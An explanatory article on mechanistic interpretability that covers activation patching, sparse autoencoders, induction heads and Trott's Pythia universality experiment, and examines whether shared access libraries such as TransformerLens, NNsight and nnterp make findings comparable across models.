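# Comparing Interpretability Findings Across AI Models Through Shared Access Interfaces

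## What interpretability researchers measure inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down how the finished model completes a sentence or refuses a request. Researchers have to work that out afterwards. They record the numbers a model produces between input and output, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. Most such studies cover a single model. When different teams study models from different companies, whether their results can be compared depends first on what each team measured.

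### One phrase through a small transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a transformer that only completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and is small enough to follow from end to end.

A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are two, "Nobel" and "Peace". For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head can copy something about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then handles each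 position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of simple units, the neurons, and adding the result back. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream on its way into layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

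In the miniature, one attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", so the vector there holds a mixture of both words. One neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture and raises the logit of "Prize". The miniature differs from real models in that no other component affects how it completes the phrase.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model based on Meta's Llama design, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A ten-token prompt therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers in the residual stream, not counting the separate outputs of heads and neurons.

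*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers added, so researchers can separate it into those parts and study what each one contributed. The paper also explains that the stream's axes are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and rotating the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. The seventeenth number in the vector therefore has no meaning of its own, and there is no reason for it to match the seventeenth number in another model.

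### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers read activations by saving copies of them while the model runs. A simple classifier trained on these copies may be able to tell true statements from false ones, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier found. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation mid-run and let the rest of the computation continue from the altered value.

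The crudest change is ablation, which removes a component's output by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many texts. The average is slightly better because zero has no special meaning in the model. If the answer gets worse, the component mattered, but it is harder to tell what it mattered for. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that a place name should follow. An ablation that disturbs any of these can make the answer worse.

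Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
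3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put back one component's saved activation from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something about which landmark the prompt names. To put a number on the movement, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and compute

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

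Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The score is 3.5/7, or one half, which means the component restores half of the behaviour.

Everything that the two prompts share stays constant, so the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Changing the landmark identifies the components that handle landmarks, while translating the sentence into Italian identifies the ones that handle language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, essentially defines the task.

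Patching results also depend on the direction of the patch. If the corrupted prompt in the miniature is made of random words, copying clean activations into the corrupted run one component at a time brings back "Prize" only when the component is the neuron's output. Restoring the attention head has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing. In the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run breaks the answer for the head, the neuron and each of the two embeddings. The first experiment tests which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests which are necessary to keep it. Two teams could therefore publish different but correct lists of important components for the same model.

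Real models also have redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that are normally idle take over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where these backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation shows only the remainder. Even the recall of simple facts is less tidy than the Colosseum example suggests. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) concludes that recall is spread across non-adjacent parts of a model, some of which duplicate each other's work.

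The third kind of change is steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding $v$ pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the other way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a successful push as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation of the behaviour, since the added vector may disturb several things at once or work by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

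### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

All these operations need a unit to act on. The obvious choice, a single neuron, usually works poorly because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with attention heads, while whole layers are too coarse.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognisable concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, including one trained to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped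 the rest. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weak signal along its neighbours' directions. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the network's nonlinearity can filter out weak signals. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and any one neuron will overlap with many of them.

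Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It would produce neurons with mixed meanings, but Barez and colleagues point to work in which such neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If the meaningful units are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each unit of a trained SAE is a latent, and the full set of latents with their directions is its dictionary. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into one coefficient per latent, and a decoder adds the directions back up:

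$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every coefficient above zero, so that the SAE learns to get by with few. (Trainers also fix the length of the directions, or build it into the penalty. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients and lengthen its directions to dodge the charge.)

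In a made-up example, the activation at "Peace" is $x = (2,\ 2.2,\ 2.1)$, and the SAE has four latents, one more than the number of dimensions. For simplicity, the encoder measures how much $x$ overlaps with each latent's decoder direction, and the decoder's bias is zero.

| Latent (invented label) | Direction | Overlap with $x$ | Encoder bias | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous word is "Nobel" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
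| This word is "Peace" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Legal text | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.56 | −1 | 0 |
| Computer code | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.34 | −1 | 0 |

The "legal text" latent overlaps slightly with the activation. This is the interference expected from superposition, and the latent's bias cancels it. Two latents remain active, and the decoder returns $2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 3 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2,\ 1.8,\ 2.4)$. The squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, for a total loss of 0.75.

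The SAE can lower that loss by making its coefficients slightly too small. If they are 1.95 and 2.95 instead of 2 and 3, the error rises to 0.255 but the penalty falls to 0.49, so the total drops to 0.745. This shrinkage is a known defect of the penalty and one reason why several sparsity rules are now in use. Some SAEs keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, while others learn a threshold for each latent.

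In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still starts from the same encoder and decoder. A latent depends on the SAE's training as well as on the model, so it may not correspond to a feature that the model uses, and researchers can only find out whether it does by intervening on it.

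A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. It describes how the model gets from one point to the next, while features and latents describe what the model represents at one point. In the miniature, the circuit for "Prize" consists of the copying head, the neuron and the connections that link them to the two embeddings. Researchers also describe circuits whose components are latents. Circuits in real models are less clean, and Barez and colleagues say a typical one explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

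### Two deception features

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to lying and deception. They warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent lies without telling any. Suppose a second developer reports a deception feature in its own model, and an outside researcher wants to compare the two findings. The shared label is weak evidence that the features match, because the second team may have worked at a different depth in the model, with a dictionary a thousand times smaller, a different sparsity rule and different text. Any of these differences could make two unrelated latents look alike or hide a real match.

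Developers and researchers could standardise four things without changing the models. One is the access calls, the software commands that fetch or overwrite an activation. With common calls, an outside researcher could run the same script on two developers' models, provided both developers give her access.

Findings can also differ because of the analysis method, even when researchers have the same access. Zhang and Nanda asked which MLP blocks GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, relies on to recall facts. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embedding, measured importance peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject with a similar one instead. The noise method gave peaks two to five times as high.

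Researchers could train a dictionary for each model using the same method, or train one dictionary that works for several models. Research groups have already published sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are one kind of learned dictionary, for some open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

Finally, researchers use evaluation tests to judge whether a finding is good. They currently grade SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions on how far they shift the output. Barez and colleagues note that all three can be used to steer a model, but their scores have no common scale. If the first deception feature came with a reconstruction score and the second with a steering result, the outside researcher could not tell which finding was better supported.

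## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Suppose the outside researcher has access to both developers' models and can use the same software and scoring method on each. She can check three different things. The first developer's finding is reproducible if she repeats its procedure on its own model and gets the same result. The findings are comparable if she can measure the same quantity in both models. The first developer's finding is general if it is also true of both models. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running its code, grades reproducibility and generalizability on separate checklists.

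### One without the next

If a team finds that head 5 in layer 9 of its model copies names, anyone with the weights can reproduce the result. But the result is not comparable across models, because head 5 in layer 9 of another model is not the counterpart of this head.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared two versions of a small transformer that predicts steps in logical proofs, one of them with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two versions' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped heavily. However, many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list, so rerunning the analysis with that rule would have reproduced the same misleading overlap. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

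Two models can also differ on a quantity that is comparable between them. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, measured how two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, handle 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust ones. For each construct, such as a `for` loop, he collected the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it, then discarded those that were also active when the keyword appeared only in a comment or a string. The share left over measures how much circuitry is specific to the construct. The two models ranked the constructs in a similar order, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But construct-specific activity peaked around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek, so a finding about which layers handle loops in one model would not hold for the other.

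The comparison is imperfect even here. Wilam counted a neuron as active in either model if its value was above 0.5 or below -0.5. Nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers met this cutoff. If Qwen's activations are larger there, the same cutoff does not measure the same thing in both models.

The word "seed" causes a related confusion because it can refer to the analysis method or to the model's training. Barez and colleagues recommend running an analysis method under several seeds and averaging the agreement between each pair of runs. This tests reproducibility, because the model stays the same. Retraining the model from a new seed produces different weights, so a finding that still holds is general, though only across nearly identical models.

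### The universality claim

Researchers were asking about generality before large language models existed. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues published "Convergent Learning", whose subtitle asks whether different neural networks learn the same representations. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues discussed universality as a hypothesis in an essay on circuits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes their account of the stakes. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If the hypothesis was mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others don't.

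Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. They find more support for the weak version because the evidence for the strong one rests mostly on similarity scores that recent studies found fragile.

### Why head numbers don't carry over, and what might

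An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}_{\ell,i}(h).$$

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 1 and 5, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's behavior. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent numberings. Before training, the heads differ only in their random starting weights, so a given job could end up in any of them.

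In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer model repeatedly from the same starting weights, each time leaving only one of the second layer's eight heads switched on. Every head learned the task, though some took longer than others.

Layer numbers are a little more comparable across models, because layers run in a fixed order. But layer 6 may be the last layer of one model and an early layer of another.

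Trott looked for better ways to match components and found a precedent in neurophysiology. Biological circuits also vary between individuals, and researchers classify cells by what they do, when they are active, what they connect to and which genes they express. He proposed five axes along which a mechanism might correspond across models.

| Axis | What corresponds | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
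| Functional | What the component does | Every model tested has heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it sits, by layer number or by fraction of total depth | These heads sit halfway through each model |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | These heads sit one layer before the heads that use their output |
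| Configurational | Which region of weight or activation space it occupies | These heads' weights occupy the same region in each model |

The configurational axis is the hardest to use because the residual stream's coordinate axes are arbitrary. A researcher would have to align two models' spaces before "the same region" meant anything. Trott's experiment leaves out the configurational axis.

### Induction heads

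Trott's best candidate for a mechanism that generalizes is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed "Mrs" last time and raises its logit. In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also holds information about "Mrs". The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

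Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens repeated once. If the sequence has $m$ tokens and $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, the head's prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{2m} A_h(i,\; i-m+1).$$

The score is a head's average attention, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the test works on any transformer, whatever its vocabulary or training text, which is a good reason to treat scores from different models as comparable.

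The results are strong on the functional axis. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and every model with more than one layer formed induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98.

The developmental axis looks just as good at first. In Olsson and colleagues' larger models, induction heads appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, whatever the model's size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, then worked out what sets the timing. They trained small models with many combinations of batch size $B$ (sequences per training step) and context size $C$ (tokens per sequence), and fitted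 the step at which induction heads emerge:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Model size made no significant difference. The formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, for a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and about 2,800 steps but only 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A milestone stated in tokens for one developer's models could therefore be wrong by a factor of eighteen for another's.

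Trott also says induction heads share a relational structure "by definition", since they work with previous-token heads. But Olsson and colleagues define induction heads only by their behaviour, and they saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one. Heads using either mechanism pass the same behavioural test. Even with the usual mechanism, the heads needn't come in pairs. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads, with much redundancy.

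A head's position is even weaker evidence that two models share a mechanism. Trott says that induction heads tend to sit at similar relative depths, but Olsson and colleagues describe two at different depths in a 40-layer model. The one at layer 7 helps with translation, and the one at layer 21 copies text literally. The high-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B are also spread over different layers.

### Trott's experiment on 36 small models

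Trott ran his own test on a simpler component, the head that attends to the previous token, which he calls a 1-back head. He used Pythia, a family of openly released models built for studying training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had added nine training runs for each of Pythia's smaller sizes. Runs of the same size share their data, code and training settings, but differ in their starting weights and in how the documents are shuffled and packed into batches.

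Trott took nine seeds each of the models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. He gave them sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, he scored each head by the average share of attention that it paid to the preceding token:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1} A_h(t+1,\; t).$$

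He then followed the highest score in each model through training. It began to climb at around 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve with the training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' top scores (R² = 0.95). The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed faster and peaked higher.

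Position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the 1-back heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott also tried a score that divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one. The timing results held with this score, but the positional results did not. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, cites a related finding that the layers of the heads that matter most for distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word also vary between seeds.

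The models do agree on timing, but the numbers overstate how closely. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and Trott used only a few after that, so heads that formed hundreds of steps apart could appear to form together. Any two curves that stay low and then rise in the same interval will also correlate strongly. Larger models may have higher peaks partly because the maximum is taken over more heads. All 36 models also used the same batch and context sizes, the two settings that predicted when induction heads form. If 1-back heads follow a similar rule, which nobody has tested here, the common onset may be due more to Pythia's training recipe than to something general about language models.

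Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend. He didn't remove the heads to see whether the models' predictions depend on them, so the functional axis remains untested.

Two training runs can have similar timing and still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how models trained with different seeds answered multiple-choice questions, scoring agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

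### How well Trott's replies hold up

One of several objections Trott answers is that interpretability studies individual models and doesn't need general laws. He replies that the field does aim for general findings, as the early universality claim shows. This is a fair description of the field, but not of every study. Someone auditing one model before its release mainly needs to be right about that model, though she still depends on generality indirectly if her method was validated only on other models.

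Another objection is that automated tools will soon map each new model from scratch, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott says that researchers would still want a vocabulary for describing how the maps differ. A stronger reply is that an automatic procedure can make two models look alike because of an arbitrary rule, as Sheng and Fu's tied heads show. Running the procedure on more models would repeat the mistake.

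He responds to the complaint that 1-back heads are too simple and the Pythia models too similar by saying that he chose an easy case on purpose, because findings that don't generalize there are unlikely to generalize anywhere. By that logic, the failure on position is the more informative result, since success in the easiest case is weak evidence about harder ones. If a mechanism changes layers between two runs of the same recipe, there is little reason to expect it to be in the same layer in different companies' models.

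Trott accepts that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits strictly must match to count as the same. Some would say a match in function is also enough, but he thinks matches on other axes add confidence. GPT-2's induction heads are evidence for his view. A researcher who disables previous-token heads to stop a model from repeating text would have no reason to expect the same result in a model that copies positions instead.

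The last objection is that, in practice, few models allow this kind of study, because most developers release neither multiple seeds nor intermediate checkpoints. Trott agrees and says the situation is even worse.

### What would a representative sample of language models be?

Trott describes a model by its architecture $A$, its initial parameters $\theta$ and its training data $D$. Nobody has a list of all the combinations of $A$, $\theta$ and $D$ that might count as language models, so researchers can't sample from them at random the way a pollster samples from a list of voters. The models that exist are also a skewed selection, because companies and laboratories built them for commercial or research purposes. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which for years drew conclusions about human minds from English speakers in Western, industrialized countries.

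Trott's 36 models all developed 1-back heads, but they shared the same training text and nearly the same recipe. They are therefore good evidence about small Pythia models but only a single data point about training recipes. If they had been random draws from some population, he could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 8% of that population lacks these heads. Olsson and colleagues' 34 models have the same weakness. Each had only one training run, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

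Popular open models create a similar problem. If one team finds a circuit in GPT-2 and ten others confirm it there, the finding is well reproduced, but it doesn't show how common the circuit is in other models. Adding a second popular model is of limited help, because the two will usually differ in architecture, data and starting weights all at once. Wilam acknowledges that the gap of 12–13 layers between his own two models could come from any difference between their training runs, and that separating the causes would take models that differ in one factor at a time.

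Researchers can train such models if they are small enough, as Aoyama and colleagues did to study batch and context size. *Position* cites a study that trained hundreds of small models to link particular attention patterns to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Experiments like these can identify which training choices a mechanism depends on. Researchers could then make a reasoned guess about a commercial model's mechanisms from its batch size, data and architecture, but developers often keep those details private.

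## What a common access interface standardizes and what it leaves unchanged

An access interface is software that provides standard calls for reading and changing a model's activations. The hope that it would let the outside researcher compare the two deception features rests on a short argument:

1. The same call returns the same kind of quantity in every model.
2. Differences in the returned values then reflect differences between the models.
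3. So the results are comparable.

Tool developers make a weaker claim than the argument above. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a small library that gives many open models one set of names, and argues that shared code makes it easier to replicate a finding and test it on other architectures. That can be true even if the argument above fails. The argument still needs testing, because a script that runs on two models without errors produces two numbers that look comparable but may not be.

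### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

Most open models run on Hugging Face's Python library, transformers. The library has separate code for each model family, with different names for the same parts. Interpretability tools have dealt with these differences in two ways.

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic and finding that independent researchers had few tools for looking inside models. Versions 1 and 2 contained a single transformer implementation, and contributors had to map every supported model into it. A script that read `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the hook point for the residual stream entering the first layer, then worked on all of them. Larson (2026), the library's new lead maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each architecture took significant work to add, and that any difference between the rebuilt model and Hugging Face's version could introduce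 a bug.

NNsight, a library from Northeastern University, wraps a model's original code without changing it. The researcher writes ordinary Python, which NNsight turns into an "intervention graph" (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Some connections in the graph copy values out of the model's computation, and others write values back in. In one example from the paper, a few lines of code set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie". The graph that combines the interventions with the model's computation can't contain loops, so within one run a researcher can use layer 3's activation to alter layer 10 but can't use layer 10's to alter layer 3.

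TransformerLens 3.0, which Larson announced in April 2026, also wraps Hugging Face's code, using one adapter per architecture. The contrast that papers from 2024 and 2025 draw between the two libraries on this point is therefore out of date. Version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families. The old implementation still runs, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

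### Same predictions, different activations

The old TransformerLens also rewrote a model's weights as it loaded them. This kept the model's predictions the same and made some analyses easier, but it changed the activations.

To see how, take the normalization step that a transformer applies before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot n + \beta, \qquad n = \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{sd}(h)}.$$

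Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, and

$$W(\gamma \odot n + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n + (W\beta + b).$$

TransformerLens combined the normalization step's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ with the matrix and bias of the next linear map, which it calls folding. The block's output stays the same, but a researcher who reads the output of the normalization step now gets the normalized vector $n$ instead of $\gamma \odot n + \beta$.

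LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream has no effect on the blocks that read it. TransformerLens used this to centre the stream, by removing the mean from everything the model writes there. The made-up activation at "Peace", $(2,\ 2.2,\ 2.1)$, has a mean of 2.1, so it would become $(-0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$. Every later block would compute the same thing as before, but the vector the researcher reads would be about 26 times shorter. An SAE trained on one version would be useless on the other. The example exaggerates the effect because its vector has only three entries, whereas in a real model the mean is one direction among hundreds or thousands.

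Llama models instead use RMSNorm, which rescales the stream without subtracting the mean. Centring would change their predictions, so the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* says to switch it off for models with RMSNorm. The same call could therefore return a centred stream for GPT-2 and an uncentred one for Llama, even within one library.

TransformerLens version 3 no longer processes a model's weights by default, which its migration guide describes as the biggest change in behaviour. The old hook names still work, so someone who ports a GPT-2 study by changing only the line that loads the model can read the same hook point and get different numbers. A researcher who knows about the change can fix this with one extra call, `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

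Whether this matters depends on what the study measures. One of the old steps subtracted the same amount from every logit at a given position. Individual logits changed, but the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" did not, so the activation patching score built from such differences comes out the same either way. Ablation with zeros is less robust. Each head in GPT-2 adds a constant to its layer's output, whatever the text, and TransformerLens moved these constants into one shared bias:

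$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_i b_V^{(i)} W_O^{(i)}.$$

Zeroing head $i$ in the original model removes its constant $b_V^{(i)} W_O^{(i)}$ along with the rest of the head's output. In the processed model, the constant is part of the shared bias, so zeroing the head does not remove it. Two teams could therefore zero the same head in the same model and measure different effects if only one team uses the processed version.

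### Renaming modules in the original code

Wrapping Hugging Face's code avoids rebuilding the model, but the names of its parts still vary from model to model. nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight, gives these parts common names when each model loads.

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` |
| Attention block in a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` |
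| Final normalization | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

It also adds calls such as `layers_output[5]`, which reads or replaces the residual stream after a layer. Some layers in Hugging Face's code return the activation itself, while others return a tuple whose first item is the activation, and these calls handle both cases. GPT-2's layers return a tuple, which is why the NNsight documentation uses `output[0]` for that model.

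In version 4.54 of transformers, Llama and Qwen layers switched from returning tuples to returning plain activations. Scripts containing `output[0]` often kept running, but the expression now selected the first prompt in a batch instead of the activations for the whole batch. A script that set `output[0]` to zero for a batch of 32 prompts would have ablated the layer for all 32 before the change, but for only one afterwards. If the ablation affects each prompt equally, the average effect falls to 1/32 of its true size and the layer looks unimportant. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. A researcher comparing a Llama model with GPT-2 could easily have mistaken the bug for a difference between the models.

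nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. Each time it loads a model, it checks four things:

- Module outputs have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers preserves the causal order of the computation.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees. They can detect an activation with the wrong shape, but two activations with the right shape can still play different roles. Llama adds the attention block's output directly to the residual stream, while Gemma 2 applies an extra normalization first. The call `attentions_output[3]` works on both models, but it returns the attention block's contribution to the stream only in Llama.

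Attention probabilities are harder to standardize. Fast attention software computes a head's output without storing the full table of probabilities, so nnterp has to switch the model to a slower implementation. It then reads the probabilities from a variable inside Hugging Face's attention code, and a new release that renames the variable can break this. Dumas lists four model classes whose support was unfinished, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The prefix-matching score for induction heads needs these probabilities, so a researcher using nnterp could not have run that test on GPT-OSS, even though the score is defined for it.

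TransformerLens has added experimental support for Mamba, an architecture with no attention heads. For Mamba-2, it can derive an "effective attention" matrix from the model's other computations, which researchers can compare with attention patterns in transformers. The comparison may be sensible, but TransformerLens reconstructs the Mamba-2 matrix, whereas a transformer uses its attention patterns in its own computation.

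The claim that the same call returns the same kind of quantity across models is therefore close to true for the output of a whole layer in ordinary transformers, as long as the weight processing matches and the software works. The claim is much weaker for anything inside a layer.

### Layer 5 in two models

Suppose the researcher uses only the safest call, `layers_output[5]`, on two models with 18 and 42 layers. Python counts from zero, so the call returns the residual stream after six layers. That is a third of the way through the smaller model and a seventh of the way through the larger one. To go a third of the way through the larger model, she would need the stream after 14 layers, or `layers_output[13]`. (She also has to watch the names. TransformerLens' `blocks.5.hook_in` reads the stream before the sixth layer, one step earlier than nnterp's `layers_output[5]`.)

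Matching layers by fraction of depth is a better guess but can still fail. Wilam's two code-writing models have similar numbers of layers, but a script that read both at the same fraction of depth would have found the peak in construct-specific activity in one and missed it in the other.

The vectors may also have different numbers of entries. The residual stream has 768 entries per token in GPT-2's smallest version and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the researcher can't subtract one vector from the other or measure the angle between them. Even if the vectors were the same size, their entries would not correspond, because the axes of each model's residual stream are arbitrary.

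The overall size of the activations is arbitrary too. Each block normalizes the stream before reading it, so doubling everything a model writes to it would leave the model's predictions essentially unchanged. Steering vectors of the same length can therefore have very different effects in two models. If a typical activation has length 20 in one model and 400 in the other, adding a steering vector of length 10 changes a typical activation by half its length in the first and by one fortieth in the second. A researcher could conclude that the second model is harder to steer when she had barely steered it. Scaling the vector in proportion to each model's typical activation length fixes this particular problem, but she has to do that herself.

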